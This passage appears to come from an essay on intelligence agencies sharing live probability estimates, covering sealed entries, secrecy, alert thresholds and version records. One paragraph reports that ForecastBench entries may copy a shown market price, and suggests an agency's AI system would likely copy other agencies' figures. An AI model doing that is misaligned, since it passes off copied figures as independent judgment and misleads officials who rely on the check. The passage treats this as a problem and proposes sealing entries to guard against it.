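The alarm works only if the figures are independent. If analysts can see the other entries, they may move towards them, and a copied figure looks like agreement. Pathologists in the time-pressure experiment moved roughly halfway towards an AI's estimate. If the State Department's analyst likewise moved halfway from 0.20 towards the average of the other two figures, the new entry would be about 0.39 and the spread would fall to 0.21, too small to prompt a call.

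AI systems may do the same. For half of its questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price taken from a public forecasting platform ten days before forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market and that none demonstrably beat it. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while the price alone would have scored 70.9. Some strong entries were within half a percentage point of the market on more than half of their forecasts. This does not prove copying, because a good forecaster may reach the same figure independently, and the human forecasters saw the prices too.

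An agency's system that could read the other agencies' figures would probably use them. Its own figure might then be more accurate, but it would be useless as a check. To prevent this, the software can keep the entries sealed until the call, since it can calculate the spread without showing analysts the figures. Sealing does not help if three agencies use the same AI model, so the record should list the model behind each figure.

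Secrets are harder to handle, and controls on who may see a report have already limited shared tools. Treverton describes A-Space, a network for analysts from different agencies, which was exempt from many such controls. When officials wanted to admit non-analysts, an argument over secrecy delayed the change for more than a year. They settled it in July 2013 by confining the most tightly controlled reporting to closed workspaces.

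An agency can share a probability more widely than the report behind it. The CIA could enter 0.90 without revealing that it had recruited someone in the foreign ministry. But if the number jumped from 0.20 to 0.90 overnight, everyone with access could infer that the CIA had learned something. The other agencies also can't judge from the number whether the source is credible. Most of the NSA's analysts were in that position in 2016 until they saw the report on Putin's aims.

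Taking the median of agencies' probabilities does not combine their evidence. If two agencies enter 0.20 and a third, the only one with a good source, enters 0.90, the median is 0.20 and the best-informed agency appears as the dissenter. Each agency should therefore state whether its entry relies on restricted reporting and name an officer who can brief a cleared colleague. Until that briefing takes place, officials should not treat the median as a joint judgment.

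### Constant change and the fixed text

A figure that changes every hour changes 168 times a week, and most of those changes will be meaningless. A probability that wavers between 0.54 and 0.56 would switch repeatedly between "roughly even chance" and "likely" on the ICD 203 scale. Readers may stop checking the figure or mistake the noise for a trend.

The software could store every change but notify officials only when the figure has moved by at least 0.10 since the last notice, or when a dissent appears or disappears. It must measure from the last notice because comparing each hour with the previous one would miss gradual changes. A figure that rises by 0.01 an hour from 0.30 reaches 0.54 within a day, and officials would receive notices at 0.40 and 0.50.

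Newspapers have faced a similar problem. Journalists and editors at the New York Times told Treverton that the pace of news had forced them to edit on the fly, and that the paper was printing more corrections. It relied on software that tracked each version and its authors. A newspaper loses some credibility when it corrects a story, but when agencies correct an estimate or warning, an official may already have acted on the earlier version.

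An official who evacuates an embassy needs a timestamped copy showing the figure, the dissents and the reasons as they stood at that time. Planners in different departments also need to work from the same version, as Smith argued in 1957 about the wording of estimates. Living Intelligence's permanent links would meet both needs, and the prediction market's administrators saved its prices every day.

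Keeping old versions also prevents agencies from misrepresenting their past judgments. Suppose an agency puts the chance of an invasion at 0.10 for 29 days, raises it to 0.90 on the thirtieth, and the invasion follows. Its last figure has an excellent Brier score of 0.01, but its average over the 30 days is 0.78, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 0.50 every day. Scoring each day's figure rewards early warning, but it also creates the kind of personal record that middle managers reportedly feared. Agencies may accept daily scoring more readily if they use the scores to improve methods and not to judge promotions.

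The written reasons for an estimate will go out of date faster than its probability, because an AI system can update the probability at any hour while the explanation beside it still describes older evidence. Intellipedia's pages fell behind events in much the same way. The software could ask the responsible analyst to confirm or rewrite the reasons whenever the probability has moved by 0.10 since the analyst last approved them. Until the analyst does so, the record should show both the new probability and the date of the old explanation.
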